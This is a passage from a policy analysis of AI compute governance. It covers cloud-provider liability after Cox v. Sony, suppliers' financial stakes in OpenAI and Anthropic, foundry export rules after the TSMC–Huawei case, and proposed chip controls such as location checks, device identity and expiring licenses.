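The harder issue is whether to punish a phone company for illegal calls it should have known about. The FCC rejected a "knew or should have known" standard in 2023 as unrealistic and potentially disruptive, but in July 2026 it asked whether to reconsider. A phone company handles too many calls to examine each one. A regulator could more fairly expect a cloud company with a dozen very large customers to know who they are and how much compute they use.

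### Cox v. Sony

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gave internet providers a reason to disconnect customers who repeatedly download pirated music, though copyright law has never directly ordered them to do so. The Act protected a provider from certain lawsuits over its customers' infringement if it adopted and reasonably carried out a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances." Providers wanted this protection because they feared that courts would otherwise hold them liable.

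Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, over its subscribers' piracy. The companies' contractor used software that looked for pirated songs online and traced them to internet connections. Over roughly two years, it sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox warned a subscriber after the second notice, then suspended service in stages, and considered termination after 13 notices.

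Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also pointed to messages in which employees seemed more concerned about losing revenue than about infringement. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement that Sony's contractor had identified. That figure comes from Cox's own legal brief, but if it is right, most people stopped long before they faced disconnection.

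A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court threw out the amount but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had continued to serve customers it knew would infringe. On March 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026).

Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no other substantial use. Cox was not liable merely for knowing about infringement and failing to stop it, because it had not actively encouraged infringement and its service had other substantial uses.

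Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She would have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, in which a court can sometimes infer intent from what the provider knew. She reasoned that Cox was not liable under that test either, because a notice identified only a connection, which anyone in a household, dormitory or coffee shop might have used. She warned that the majority's rule would let a provider knowingly sell a connection to someone whom a more careful competitor had just cut off for piracy.

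The head of the US Copyright Office told senators in May that the Cox v. Sony decision had left "a bit of a hole in the law", according to Holland & Knight (2026). IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026) replies that the decision did not end the industry's cooperation against piracy. Both can be right, because providers may keep warning and disconnecting infringers even though they now have much less legal reason to do so.

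### Whether a compute provider could be liable today

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* predicts that *Cox* will also make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' copyright infringement. The decision does not directly govern other kinds of harm, but the Supreme Court has been similarly cautious about liability for those. It rejected claims that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the terrorists' posts, in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), and that gunmakers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels, in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025).

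Suppose a cloud company rents 20,000 chips to a lab that it knows has skipped its safety tests, and criminals later use the resulting model to shut down a hospital. If the patients sue the cloud company, it can point out that the chips have countless lawful uses and that it never encouraged the attack. It could not claim, as Cox did, that it didn't know who the customer was. But even on Sotomayor's approach, the patients would have to show that the company intended to help with the wrongdoing or was practically certain that it would follow, and knowing that a lab is careless is far from enough to show either.

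The patients would also have to identify a wrong that the company had aided, and skipping a safety test is usually legal. They might have a stronger claim under state negligence law, which can hold people liable for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk, but applying that principle to rented computing would be a considerable stretch.

A compute provider therefore faces little legal risk from merely continuing to serve a reckless lab, unless a statute or regulation creates one. Export law already does so through the BIS data center rule of November 2026, which depends on what the supplier knows.

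*Cox* may have one benefit for safety, because a cautious provider might avoid looking at its customers' usage if knowledge alone made it liable. A better statute would penalize specific failures that a provider can avoid without guessing what its customer intends, such as not reporting a large training run or not checking a register. Congress could also let courts order a provider to cut off a customer without finding the provider at fault. The Copyright Office suggested such "no-fault injunctions" as one response to *Cox*.

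### A register for AI developers

Congress could adapt the robocall register to AI by forbidding compute providers to supply more than a set amount of compute to any developer not on an official list. To join the list, a developer would file the kind of evidence a provider might otherwise demand, such as a security audit and a testing plan. The provider would only have to check the developer's name against the list and measure its usage. A cloud company that served unlisted developers could lose the right to buy chips or rent capacity from larger companies, just as a phone company can lose its place on the robocall register for accepting calls from a company the FCC has removed.

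Officials would have perhaps a few dozen developers to review, compared with 11,000 phone companies, so they could read every filing before approving it. They would need to, because the mass removals of 2025 show that a regulator with too many filings ends up penalizing companies for missing paperwork. A removed developer would also struggle to return under a new name if it needed thousands of connected chips.

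The regulator would have to act faster than the FCC did with Belthrough. It could suspend a developer's access to additional chips while it investigated, and leave enough chips running to preserve the model. Because idle chips are expensive, the developer would need a quick way to challenge a mistaken suspension.

The phone register works partly because a scam call to Americans, even from abroad, must pass through a company that the FCC can punish. But a developer can train a model on foreign chips or its own chips, without using any American provider, and then offer it to Americans over the internet. A compute register would therefore have to cover companies' own data centers, and it would need either similar rules in other countries or continued control over where advanced chips go.

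## Whether a provider would refuse its largest customers

When no rule forbids a cloud company from serving a lab, the company has to weigh the risk of serving it against the revenue it would lose by refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic buy more AI compute under contract than anyone else, and a provider would now lose so much revenue by refusing them that it seems very unlikely to do so voluntarily on safety grounds.

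### What suppliers own in the labs

Amazon and Google supply Anthropic and are also two of its largest shareholders. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected its public offering to leave Amazon with 14.7 percent of the company and Google with 13.7 percent. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8 percent by converting the rest of its loans into shares. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of stock alongside the offering, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC's investment arm agreed to buy another $6 billion between them.

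Microsoft's most important stake is in OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company after it restructured in October 2025, though later fundraising has probably diluted that. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion in it and Amazon up to $50 billion. Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to OpenAI.

These stakes already affect the suppliers' results. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon and Google Are Sitting on a $411 Billion Anthropic Windfall*, puts the two companies' combined windfall at $411 billion, which is more than the market value of most listed companies.

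The suppliers' shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate class of non-voting stock, held mostly by business partners. The founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Amazon therefore cannot vote to tighten or weaken safety tests.

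### How much future revenue two labs owe

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI compute, including $730.4 billion from OpenAI and $671.5 billion from Anthropic. The total counts some contracts at the maximum the customer may spend, so the labs will probably pay less.

| Supplier | Stake in the two labs | Signed contracts with them |
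|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None known | About $300 billion, all from OpenAI |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, and some Anthropic stock | About $295 billion |
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic, and some OpenAI stock | $248 billion |
| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic | At least $121 billion from Anthropic |
| SpaceX | None known, but it owns a rival lab | Up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic |

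These contracts make up much of what the cloud companies expect to earn. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put its contracted future revenue from business customers at $677 billion on September 30, 2026, up 73 percent in a year. In January 2026, when the figure was $625 billion, Microsoft said about 45 percent of it came from OpenAI. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19 percent of the roughly $578 billion that customers have contracted to pay Amazon Web Services.

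The labs also matter to current revenue. Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, as Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. In the following quarter OpenAI paid it $10 billion, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), which is about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter. SpaceX is more exposed, since it now makes more than half its money from Anthropic and Google, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

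The contracts make a refusal risky. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, except for Microsoft capacity that never arrives, Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it. If Amazon suspended Anthropic without clear grounds in the contract, that could be such a breach, and Amazon might lose its claim to whatever remained of a $110 billion minimum.

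### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a provider cares only about money. It will refuse a lab if

chance of being held responsible × penalty > lost profit + lost equity value

Suppose a provider earns $3 billion a year from a reckless lab and would lose $2 billion on its shares in the lab if it refused to serve it. Refusing would then cost the provider $5 billion in the first year. If it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone will hold it responsible for serving the lab, it will refuse only if the penalty is above $25 billion, since 20 percent of $25 billion is $5 billion.

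These numbers are invented, but the profit is realistic. Sean says Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year, which would yield about $3 billion in profit at a 27 percent margin. The equity loss is probably too low. If Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are worth about as much as Ehsan's headline figure, a refusal that cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent would cost the two companies roughly $41 billion together.

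The 20 percent estimate is also generous. A provider is held responsible only if the lab causes serious harm, investigators trace the harm to a model trained on the provider's chips, and a court or regulator blames the provider. Chances of 50, 80 and 50 percent for these three steps multiply to 20 percent. But after *Cox*, a provider that merely kept serving a careless lab might face only a 2 percent chance at the last step. The combined chance would be 0.8 percent, and the penalty would have to exceed $625 billion.

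A $25 billion penalty would take more than half of Microsoft's operating income for the quarter that ended in September. By comparison, TD Bank paid $3.1 billion for one of the worst compliance failures in American banking. Microsoft could pay $25 billion, but no law lets a regulator impose a penalty that large for renting chips to a careless lab.

### What would change the result

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. Dollar figures are in billions.

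| Situation | Chance of being held responsible | Cost of refusing | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 3 + 2 = 5 | 25 |
| Another customer takes the chips and replaces two thirds of the profit | 20% | 1 + 2 = 3 | 15 |
| The refused lab may sue, at an expected cost of 2 | 20% | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 35 |
| The law requires refusal, and officials can easily check | 90% | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5.6 |
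| The law protects any provider that completed certain checks | 2% | 3 + 2 = 5 | 250 |
| All providers refuse, and the lab fixes the problem in a month | 20% | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 6.3 |
| All providers refuse, and the lab never recovers | 20% | 3 + 10 = 13 | 65 |

A legal duty helps mainly by raising the chance of punishment. Regulators no longer have to connect the provider to a disaster, because serving an unlicensed lab is itself the violation, and they can prove it with billing records. The penalty could also be a one-year ban on buying advanced chips instead of a fine, which would cost a large cloud company far more than $5.6 billion.

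A "safe harbor" rule protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, and those conditions determine whether the rule encourages refusal. Protecting a provider that refuses a customer in good faith removes the expected cost of a lawsuit, which lowers the necessary penalty from $35 billion to $25 billion in this example. Protecting a provider that completes a checklist before serving a customer discourages refusal, because the provider can then serve a lab it has reason to distrust without risking liability. A legislature might want both protections, since the second limits de-risking, but it should withdraw the checklist protection when the provider learns that a lab has lied.

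If all providers refuse together, the lab cannot move its business to a competitor, so each provider loses a month's profit instead of the customer. However, a lab with no compute at all may quickly lose users and staff, which would hurt its shareholders. Providers that own large stakes in the lab would therefore want a joint refusal to be brief, even if the lab had not really fixed the problem. Providers would probably also need a statute permitting joint refusals to avoid trouble under competition law.

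The same model explains de-risking. If a startup brings a provider $20 million in profit and the provider owns no stake in it, the provider does better to refuse the startup once the possible penalty exceeds $100 million.

### Auditors and rating agencies

Company auditors and credit rating agencies have faced a similar conflict of interest for decades, because the companies they judge usually pay them. Economists have studied whether this makes them lenient, and the evidence that it does is stronger for rating agencies than for auditors.

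Until the early 1970s, investors paid for bond ratings. Moody's then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, mostly for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit. The comparison is persuasive because the bonds were the same and only one agency had changed who paid.

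Credit rating agencies favored large customers in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Structured Debt Ratings* (2015), Matthias Efing and Harald Hau found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, even after accounting for the risk of the loans behind the securities. The favoritism was greatest for the most complex deals. Evidence about an AI model's safety is also complex, so a provider could easily interpret it in a large customer's favor.

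Auditors have a better record with large clients. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) examined local offices of the five biggest accounting firms and found no sign that an office went easier on clients that supplied more of its income. Auditors were, if anything, stricter with them, apparently because a large client's collapse would do more damage to the firm's reputation and lead to bigger lawsuits. Research on the fees auditors earned from consulting is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) linked high fees to signs of manipulated earnings, while DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that such fees did not make auditors less likely to warn that a client might fail. Even if auditors are strict on average, individual failures can be disastrous. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, and Andersen approved accounts that contributed to the collapse of both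 companies.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several rules at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

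A compute provider has a deeper conflict of interest than US rules allow for auditors or rating agencies. An auditor cannot own any shares in a client, and a recognized rating agency cannot rate a company that supplied 10 percent or more of its revenue in the previous year. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft exceeded that share in the latest quarter, and SpaceX is far beyond it. Auditors also have a reason to be strict that providers lack, because investors can sue over the public opinions auditors sign. A provider would be closer to that position if it had to state publicly that a customer had met the requirements.

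### Why an investor might be strict

Owning a stake in a lab could also make a provider more careful, because the lab's shares might become worthless if its model caused a disaster. Suppose the stake is worth $50 billion and refusing service would reduce its value by $2 billion. Refusal would make financial sense if it removed a disaster risk of more than 4 percent, because 4 percent of $50 billion is $2 billion. If refusal would also lose the provider $3 billion in profit, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

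The argument is sound, but it covers only part of the danger. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while a disaster might do far more harm than that to everyone else. The provider also gains from refusing only if that prevents the disaster. If the lab moves to another supplier, the provider gives up the profit and still owns shares in a dangerous company.

Large investors can get information that ordinary suppliers cannot. Anthropic's filing includes an investors' rights agreement, one of 33 exhibits that Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Such agreements usually give investors the right to see financial statements and sometimes to inspect company records, but rarely to see the results of dangerous-capability tests. An investor that wanted those results would have to negotiate for them separately, ideally before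 investing.

Suppliers have already attached other conditions to their financing. Zinner reports that Google's offer of up to $20 billion in further financing depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon will release up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. These conditions reward growth, but a similar clause could require an independent auditor to confirm a security level before each payment. Withholding one payment would be a much milder penalty than switching off the machines.

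Providers also have reputations to protect, as Microsoft showed when it withdrew services from an Israeli military unit. A cloud company might similarly refuse to host one controversial product from an AI lab while still supplying the computing power to train the lab's next model.

Government contracts are another possible source of pressure, but governments may want something other than safety. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Microsoft, Google and Amazon said they would keep offering Anthropic's models to customers outside defense work. Their decision helped a lab that was defending its own safety limits, but it also suggests that suppliers are reluctant to drop a major lab even when a powerful customer objects to it.

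### What providers have done with their leverage

No compute provider is widely known to have withheld capacity from a frontier lab on safety grounds. Such a case could have gone unnoticed, since a supplier's private warning might work precisely because neither side wants to publicize it.

Elon Musk came closest to a public threat in May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. In posts quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Musk said he had first spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure their model was good for humanity, and had been impressed. He added that SpaceX could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity," according to Fortune (2026). The companies' announcement did not mention this condition.

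Musk described a kind of safety check followed by conditional service, which is roughly what advocates of enforcement by compute owners want. But he named no standard, no evidence Anthropic would have to supply and no independent judge. The known contract terms let either company leave for any reason once an initial period ends. Musk soon gave a commercial reason for wanting that freedom. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him saying SpaceX might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight."

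In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that SpaceX could also cancel to raise the price, by waiting for a shortage and then offering Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the rate. Musk replied that the clause was a risk for SpaceX too, since it would lose revenue if compute became cheap, according to *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix New Media). If SpaceX cancelled and cited safety, outsiders would have good reason to suspect one of these other motives.

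A provider has used its leverage to support a lab's chief executive rather than restrain him. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to go, and the board reinstated Altman within days. Microsoft was protecting its investment and its supply of models, and it had no duty to ask whether the board's complaint was justified. The episode shows how much influence a major supplier can have over a lab when the supplier's own money is at stake.

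### Which labs a supplier could refuse

A cloud provider's refusal works only on a lab that needs another company's data centers. Google and Meta train mostly in their own, so Google's cloud division would have to refuse Google DeepMind, and Google's chief executive could overrule it. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by describing its compute as internal. Treating the internal division as a customer would produce records of what it used, but someone outside the company would still need the power to order a refusal.

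Even companies with their own data centers rent some capacity. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, as Kowalski (2026) reports in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, and Meta has signed compute contracts worth $65.2 billion. Losing a supplier might delay their plans, but most of their chips would keep running.

SpaceX is both a lab and a provider. It trains its Grok models in its Colossus 2 data center, and Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that it gave Anthropic the use of all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. It would be unusually easy for SpaceX to refuse Anthropic, since it has no known stake in the company and could use the returned chips for Grok or rent them to someone else. But it would be an awkward judge of safety, because refusing Anthropic would weaken a rival and SpaceX's own lab received a failing grade in the Future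 of Life Institute's index.

Google faces a milder version of this conflict. Refusing to serve Anthropic would help Google's Gemini models but hurt its investment in Anthropic. Amazon owns stock in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if it refused to serve one, some of that lab's customers might move to the other, offsetting part of Amazon's loss. A regulator that relied on providers' judgment would have to work out these competing interests for every refusal, and the interests change with each funding round.

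OpenAI and Anthropic remain the labs that outside suppliers could seriously hurt, but both have spread their business among several suppliers. Oracle has the largest share of OpenAI's signed compute contracts, about 41 percent. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new compute in the October 2025 restructuring, which made it easier for OpenAI to sign with others. Anthropic buys compute from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and from the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

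SpaceX has the weakest long-term commitment to Anthropic of any of its suppliers, but it may have the most immediate power over it. Zinner reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX would reach about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the chips arrive. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year. SpaceX can end its agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that run out in January and March 2027. Anthropic could use those 90 days to finish a short training run or look for other chips, so ending the agreements is a poor way to stop a dangerous run that has already started.

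A lab that lost a big supplier would find it expensive to replace. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company named this as one of two main reasons for its loss. Supply is also tight, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic to need even more compute than it has already ordered. A lab would also have to adapt its software if the new supplier used different chips, though Anthropic already runs its models on chips designed by Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

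A refusal by one provider would therefore be very expensive for OpenAI or Anthropic. It might persuade a lab to accept an audit that cost less than switching providers, but it probably could not stop a lab that was determined to continue and could still raise money.

The share of compute that a cloud company can withhold may also shrink. Anthropic has begun leasing equipment directly from the chip designer Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of cash rent. Zinner adds that Anthropic has committed to buy an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity on Google's chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. As labs lease or buy more of their own machines, the companies able to refuse them will increasingly be those that design, make and finance the chips.

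## What chipmakers and foundries can control after a sale

A chipmaker can refuse a sale, but after a sale the buyer owns the chip and can move or resell it within the limits of export law. Patent law gives the chipmaker almost no control over the chip after that. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a sale ends the seller's patent rights in that item, whatever conditions the seller attached and wherever the sale took place. Lexmark had sold discounted toner cartridges to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. It sued for patent infringement when other companies bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them.

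Lexmark could still sue its own customers for breach of contract. Similarly, if a Malaysian data center promised Nvidia not to resell 1,000 chips and then resold them, Nvidia could sue the data center but would have no patent claim against the new owner. Lexmark had also put a microchip in each discounted cartridge to block refills, but its competitors learned to defeat the microchips.

Export law also binds later owners who never dealt with the maker. In its 2025 guidance, BIS also suggests that sellers ask each buyer to attest that it will pass the export rules on to its own customers, but these promises fail once one buyer in the chain is dishonest.

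### The leverage that remains

A chipmaker still has several ways to put pressure on a customer after delivery:

- Future supply: it can delay or refuse the customer's next order.
- Software licenses: Nvidia licenses the drivers its chips need, and can limit their use. Its license for consumer graphics drivers, for example, has barred most data center use since about 2018.
- Updates: it can withhold security fixes and software that makes the chips faster.
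- Support and repairs: large clusters break down constantly. Meta reported that faulty chips or chip memory interrupted its training of Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, 220 times in 54 days.
- Contract terms: it can reserve the right to inspect the chips, forbid resale or buy the chips back.

These measures work best on a frontier lab or cloud company that wants the next generation of chips and needs to avoid long breakdowns. They would take weeks or months to have much effect, so they are a poor way to stop a training run that is already under way. They work less well on a smuggler, who can buy through a front company, download the drivers and do without support.

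A chipmaker has more control when it leases equipment than when it sells it, because it remains the owner and can demand the equipment back under the lease. Broadcom's lease to Anthropic could in principle include safety conditions, though Broadcom would then face the same financial conflict as a cloud provider.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

Foundries can also refuse an order before making a chip. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after US export rules cut the Chinese company off. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found that TSMC had made the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC informed the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

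The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's more powerful Ascend 910C uses two dies, so even the lower number could have supplied about a million chips.

BIS added Sophgo to its list of restricted companies in January 2025. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. Neither BIS nor TSMC appears to have announced a fine since.

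A foundry works from the customer's design files, so TSMC was well placed to see that it was making a large AI chip. It apparently did not know who would end up with the chip. Once it found out, it could stop making the dies, but it had no way to recall or disable those it had already delivered.

### The foundry rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that makes foundries assume the worst about advanced chips. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025) explains, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made with a "16/14 nanometer" process or a more advanced one is a restricted data center chip. Logic chips are those that process data, including the processors in phones and laptops, so the presumption covers many harmless products. The foundry can overcome it in three ways:

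- An approved or authorized designer attests that the chip's performance is below the export limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Packaging means mounting the die in a finished component, sometimes with memory beside it.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved makes the same attestation.

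For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that large AI models need, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion. The limit is sensible because a foundry can estimate the transistor count from the die's size and the manufacturing process, without relying on the designer's figures.

To become approved, a designer must describe its ownership and products to BIS and agree to on-site reviews. Authorized status was meant to be easier to get. A designer qualified if it was headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and gave the foundry information to report to BIS. Since April 13, 2026, it has also had to apply for approval, and it loses authorized status 180 days after applying.

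In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, in the same rule that restricted remote access through data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, if a chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized, whether the foundry or packaging company can still overcome the presumption now depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A low transistor count would presumably no longer be enough for a designer in Sophgo's position. But a front company in a third country could still conceal its Chinese customer, and the foundry would have to discover the customer through ordinary background checks.

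The foundry rule has an enforcement advantage over cloud rules because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its refusal alone can stop a design from reaching mass production. But the rule does not cover how anyone uses the chips, and foundries cannot check that after delivery.

### Technical controls

Engineers have proposed controls on or inside the chip that keep working after a sale. The table lists four, roughly from most to least mature.

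| Control | What exists | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by response time | Optional Nvidia software and demonstrations on H100s | A stolen signing key, or a chip that never answers |
| Signed device identity | Built into the H100 and later Nvidia data center chips | Physical extraction of the key |
| License that expires | Common for software, but only designs for AI chips | Tampering with the chip, or theft of the issuer's key |
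| Hardware that enforces rules on use | Crude limits on consumer chips, and designs for AI chips | Tampering, disguised work, or chips without the hardware |

### Checking where a chip is

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. The chip can be no farther away than

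distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

In a round trip of one millisecond, a signal can travel at most 150 kilometers each way (300,000 kilometers per second × 0.001 seconds ÷ 2). Light in an optical fiber travels about a third more slowly, which would reduce the distance to 100 kilometers. A careful inspector would still use 150, because a smuggler could send the signal by microwave link at nearly the full speed of light.

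Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Suppose a data center in Singapore buys a chip and secretly sends it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. Its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds, so any faster reply would prove that the chip was not in Shenzhen. A slow reply would not prove that the chip had been moved, because the network might just be busy. The time the chip takes to produce the signature also adds to the delay, and every extra 10 milliseconds adds 1,500 kilometers to the possible distance.

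This method can't always show which side of a nearby border a chip is on. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi within one millisecond could still be just inside China. Using several servers in different directions would narrow the area.

Researchers have demonstrated location checks on Nvidia H100s (Dorsey 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). In December 2025, Nvidia announced that it had developed technology that could meet some of the requirements of a proposed tracking law (*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). Reuters reported that customers could choose whether to install the software, which would estimate a chip's location partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia now also has a product, Fleet Intelligence, that customers can use to monitor large numbers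 of chips.

An optional location check can help an honest data center prove it still has its chips, but a smuggler would not install it. Even if the check were compulsory, the maker could not tell whether a chip that did not respond was in China, in storage or broken. The maker or regulator would have to send someone to look.

Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the signing key the main security problem. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer near the server, and that computer would answer on time while the real chip worked elsewhere. They also describe a low-tech alternative, in which inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could start immediately, but only if the data center or its government let them in.

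### Proving which chip it is

The same kind of key gives each chip an identity that is hard to copy. Nvidia builds a unique key into each H100, mainly so that customers using confidential computing can confirm that a chip is genuine. A regulator could use these identities to keep a register of chips and their owners. If a missing chip later connected to Nvidia's servers for an update, the company could recognize it and withhold the update.

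Physical access makes the key easier to steal, because a smuggler who has the hardware can try attacks that a remote hacker could not. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD servers that used a device costing less than $1,000. The device read data passing between the processor and its memory, which let the researchers extract keys that sign attestations. They also showed how an attacker with such a key could undermine the attestations of an Nvidia chip in the same server, although they did not extract the Nvidia chip's own key.

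An inspector can make a stolen key less useful by comparing records. The inspector would have a reason to visit if the same identity appeared in two places, or if a chip was reported idle while its server drew full power.

### Licenses that expire

Location and identity checks only provide information, but a license that expires could stop a chip from running. The chip would need a new signed permission every few weeks, and would slow down or stop if none arrived. The license would work even on a smuggled chip that never went online, whereas a remote off-switch works only if a command reaches the chip.

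Software companies already use this method. Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which divides one chip among several users, checks for a valid license and reduces performance if it finds none. The chip itself needs no license, so an owner can remove the software and keep using the chip.

Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip. Each block controls some of the circuits the chip needs to work. It holds an allowance that shrinks with every computation, and it checks the signature on a new license before refilling the allowance. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's total. An attacker would have to disable many blocks to use the chip without a license, but no single protective casing surrounds them all.

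Suppose a lab uses 20,000 H100s for a 145-day training run and each license lasts 30 days. The lab would need four renewals. If the issuer refused the third, on day 90, the run would stop about 62 percent of the way through. The lab could save its work, but it could not continue on those chips without a new license or a way around the control.

Whoever holds the issuer's signing key could stop every licensed chip by refusing to renew its license, and a thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licenses. The issuer would therefore need security at least as strong as the labs it supervised. A long license would limit the harm from a mistaken refusal but give a dangerous training run more time.

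### Hardware that enforces rules on use

The most ambitious proposals would have chips allow some kinds of work and block others. Nvidia tried a simple version in 2021, when it wanted to keep cryptocurrency miners from buying up graphics cards meant for video games. Its RTX 3060 card detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. By May 2022, the mining company NiceHash had software that restored full speed on nearly all cards with the limit. A government or frontier lab trying to break a similar control would have far more to spend than the people who broke this one for modest profits.

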